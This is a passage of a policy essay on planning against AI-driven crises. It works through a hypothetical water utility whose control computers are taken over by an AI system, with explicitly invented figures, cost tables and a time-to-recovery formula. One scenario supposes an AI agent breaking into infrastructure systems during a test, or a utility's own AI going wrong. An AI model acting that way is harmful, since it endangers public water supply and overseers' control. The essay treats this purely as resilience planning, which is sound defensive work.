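Suppose a water utility serves a city from 24 pumping and treatment sites, and an AI system breaks into the computers that control them. Staff must restore safe control before the city runs short of clean water. The figures that follow are invented, and a real utility would have to measure its own.

Planners start with a list of scenarios, as Davis did. A criminal gang might demand a ransom. A foreign government might attack many utilities at the beginning of a war. A former employee might use an open-weight model to attack the utility. An AI agent might enter the utility's systems by accident during a test, or the utility's own AI software might go wrong. These five cases have different causes, but in all of them the staff can no longer trust the control computers.

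The mission is therefore to restore safe control, and the deadline depends on how much water the storage tanks hold. If they hold 18 hours of water and the fire department needs a third of it in reserve, the utility has 12 hours. Davis similarly derived his 100-kilometer goal from the map.

For the mission to succeed, staff must notice the intrusion, disconnect the computers, operate the sites by hand, and confirm with independent tests that the water is safe. They don't need to rebuild the computers within 12 hours if they can run the sites without them. Small Wars Journal argues for such fallbacks and suggests that a key lapse in the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline may have been poor preparation for shutting down and restarting the pipeline manually.

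The time to safe control can be written as

hours = D + 1 + (24 ÷ C) × h

where D is the time to notice and disconnect, C is the number of crews, and h is the time each crew needs at a site, including travel and water tests. The extra hour is for calling in the crews. With a delay of two hours, six crews and 1.5 hours per site, the utility needs nine hours. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time and then together.

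| Circumstances | Hours to safe control |
|---|---|
| Favorable case | 9 |
| Staff need six hours to notice and disconnect | 13 |
| Only four crews are available | 12 |
| Each site takes three hours | 15 |
| All three | 25 |

In the worst combination, the utility needs more than twice the time it has, but planners who considered only the favorable case would think it was ready.

The utility is willing to spend $1.2 million. It could install gauges that do not depend on the control computers, so that staff notice and disconnect within an hour. It could train four more crews from its own staff, or sign an agreement to borrow four from neighboring utilities. It could also fit better hand controls, which would halve the time at each site. The next table assumes all three circumstances are unfavorable.

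| Purchase | Cost ($ million) | Hours if only this utility is attacked | Hours if its neighbors are attacked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Gauges | 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| Gauges and borrowed crews | 0.7 | 11 | 20 |
| Gauges and own extra crews | 1.1 | 11 | 11 |
| Hand controls and own extra crews | 1.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Gauges, hand controls and own extra crews | 2.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

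Combining the gauges with the utility's own extra crews is the only option that meets the deadline in both cases within the budget. The last option is faster, but the utility can meet the deadline without it, so planners using the metric have a reason to stop at $1.1 million.

A named threat would change the answer. If planners were confident they faced a gang that extorts one utility at a time, the utility could borrow crews from its neighbors and save $400,000. If they expected a foreign state to attack a whole region, the utility could not rely on borrowed crews, because the neighbors would need them. Small Wars Journal raises the same concern about simultaneous AI attacks, since American emergency planning has long relied on help from unaffected regions. A state might also keep attacking for weeks, and the utility would then need relief shifts and spare parts, which a 12-hour deadline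 does not cover.

Knowing what the intruder is would also help during the incident. If it is a stray test agent, a call to its developer might end the intrusion. But the crews should start driving to the pumps before anyone has identified the intruder.

### The case for planning against particular threats

Mengesha and colleagues' own ratings are part of the case against relying on general preparedness. Getting government institutions to act and working with other countries ranked near the top when the researchers counted the scenarios in which each capability would help without serious side effects. When they counted only scenarios in which a capability would change the course of the crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent and containing a deployed model in 32 percent, the highest share of any capability rated. The ratings are preliminary, but the pattern is plausible, because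 better coordination helps a little in almost any crisis, while cutting off a dangerous model may end one. Biodefense planners similarly need specific treatments such as botulinum antitoxin as well as general equipment such as ventilators.

The sources of the most capable AI are easier to list than its users, because only a few companies can train a leading model. Governments can inspect these companies, require tests for particular dangers, and prepare to shut down a specific system. Much of this is impossible once a model's weights are public. A defender who treats every source as unknown would miss the best opportunity to prevent harm, which is before dangerous capabilities spread.

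For some decisions it also matters which country has the AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants debated how American security would suffer if China, rather than an American company, were first to build artificial general intelligence. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. For that, a government needs intelligence about the other country's programs and intentions, which stronger hospitals and water systems would not provide. It may also need to negotiate.

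The Institute for Defense Analyses' rule, which reserves threat-based planning for recognizable threats, works fairly well for AI. It supports specific plans for the leading developers, rival states' AI programs and dangers such as engineered pandemics that require specialized products, but not for people who download open-weight models or accidents from unexpected sources. As abilities spread from a few companies to many users, defenders will have to move them from threat-based to capabilities-based planning, and may have only months to do it.

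### Guarding against vagueness and runaway costs

The Pentagon never turned its vaguest goals, such as "persistent surveillance", into tests. "AI resilience" could easily become another such goal. A usable goal, like the 12-hour goal, includes a result, a deadline and the conditions under which the defender must achieve it. The utility can check its progress with an unannounced drill on a holiday night, when few crews are available.

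Someone who isn't asking for money should choose the test cases. A cybersecurity company has an incentive to emphasize the attacks its product stops, much as the Navy's analysts favored naval wars. A few demanding cases are enough if together they strain every important component. Defenders also need to replace the cases as AI changes. Mengesha and colleagues point out that American planners were still using a capability list based on scenarios from the mid-2000s long after the threats had changed. They recommend agreeing in advance on the events that would trigger a review.

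A city council or legislature has to set a spending limit before planners compare their options. Planners should then rank purchases by how much each improves on the existing defense, using rough estimates of how likely the scenarios are, and show how the ranking changes if those estimates are wrong. They should rank "no regret" investments the same way, since nearly any security product would be of some use to someone, and reviewers who approve every proposal are probably not setting priorities.

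For an expensive defense against a single danger, defenders can instead keep a tested design, a small stock and a plan for rapid production. This might have helped the Pentagon with mine-resistant vehicles. Defenders also have to decide beforehand what evidence would trigger production and who could order it. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left this decision out of their method, but in Iraq it caused most of the delay.
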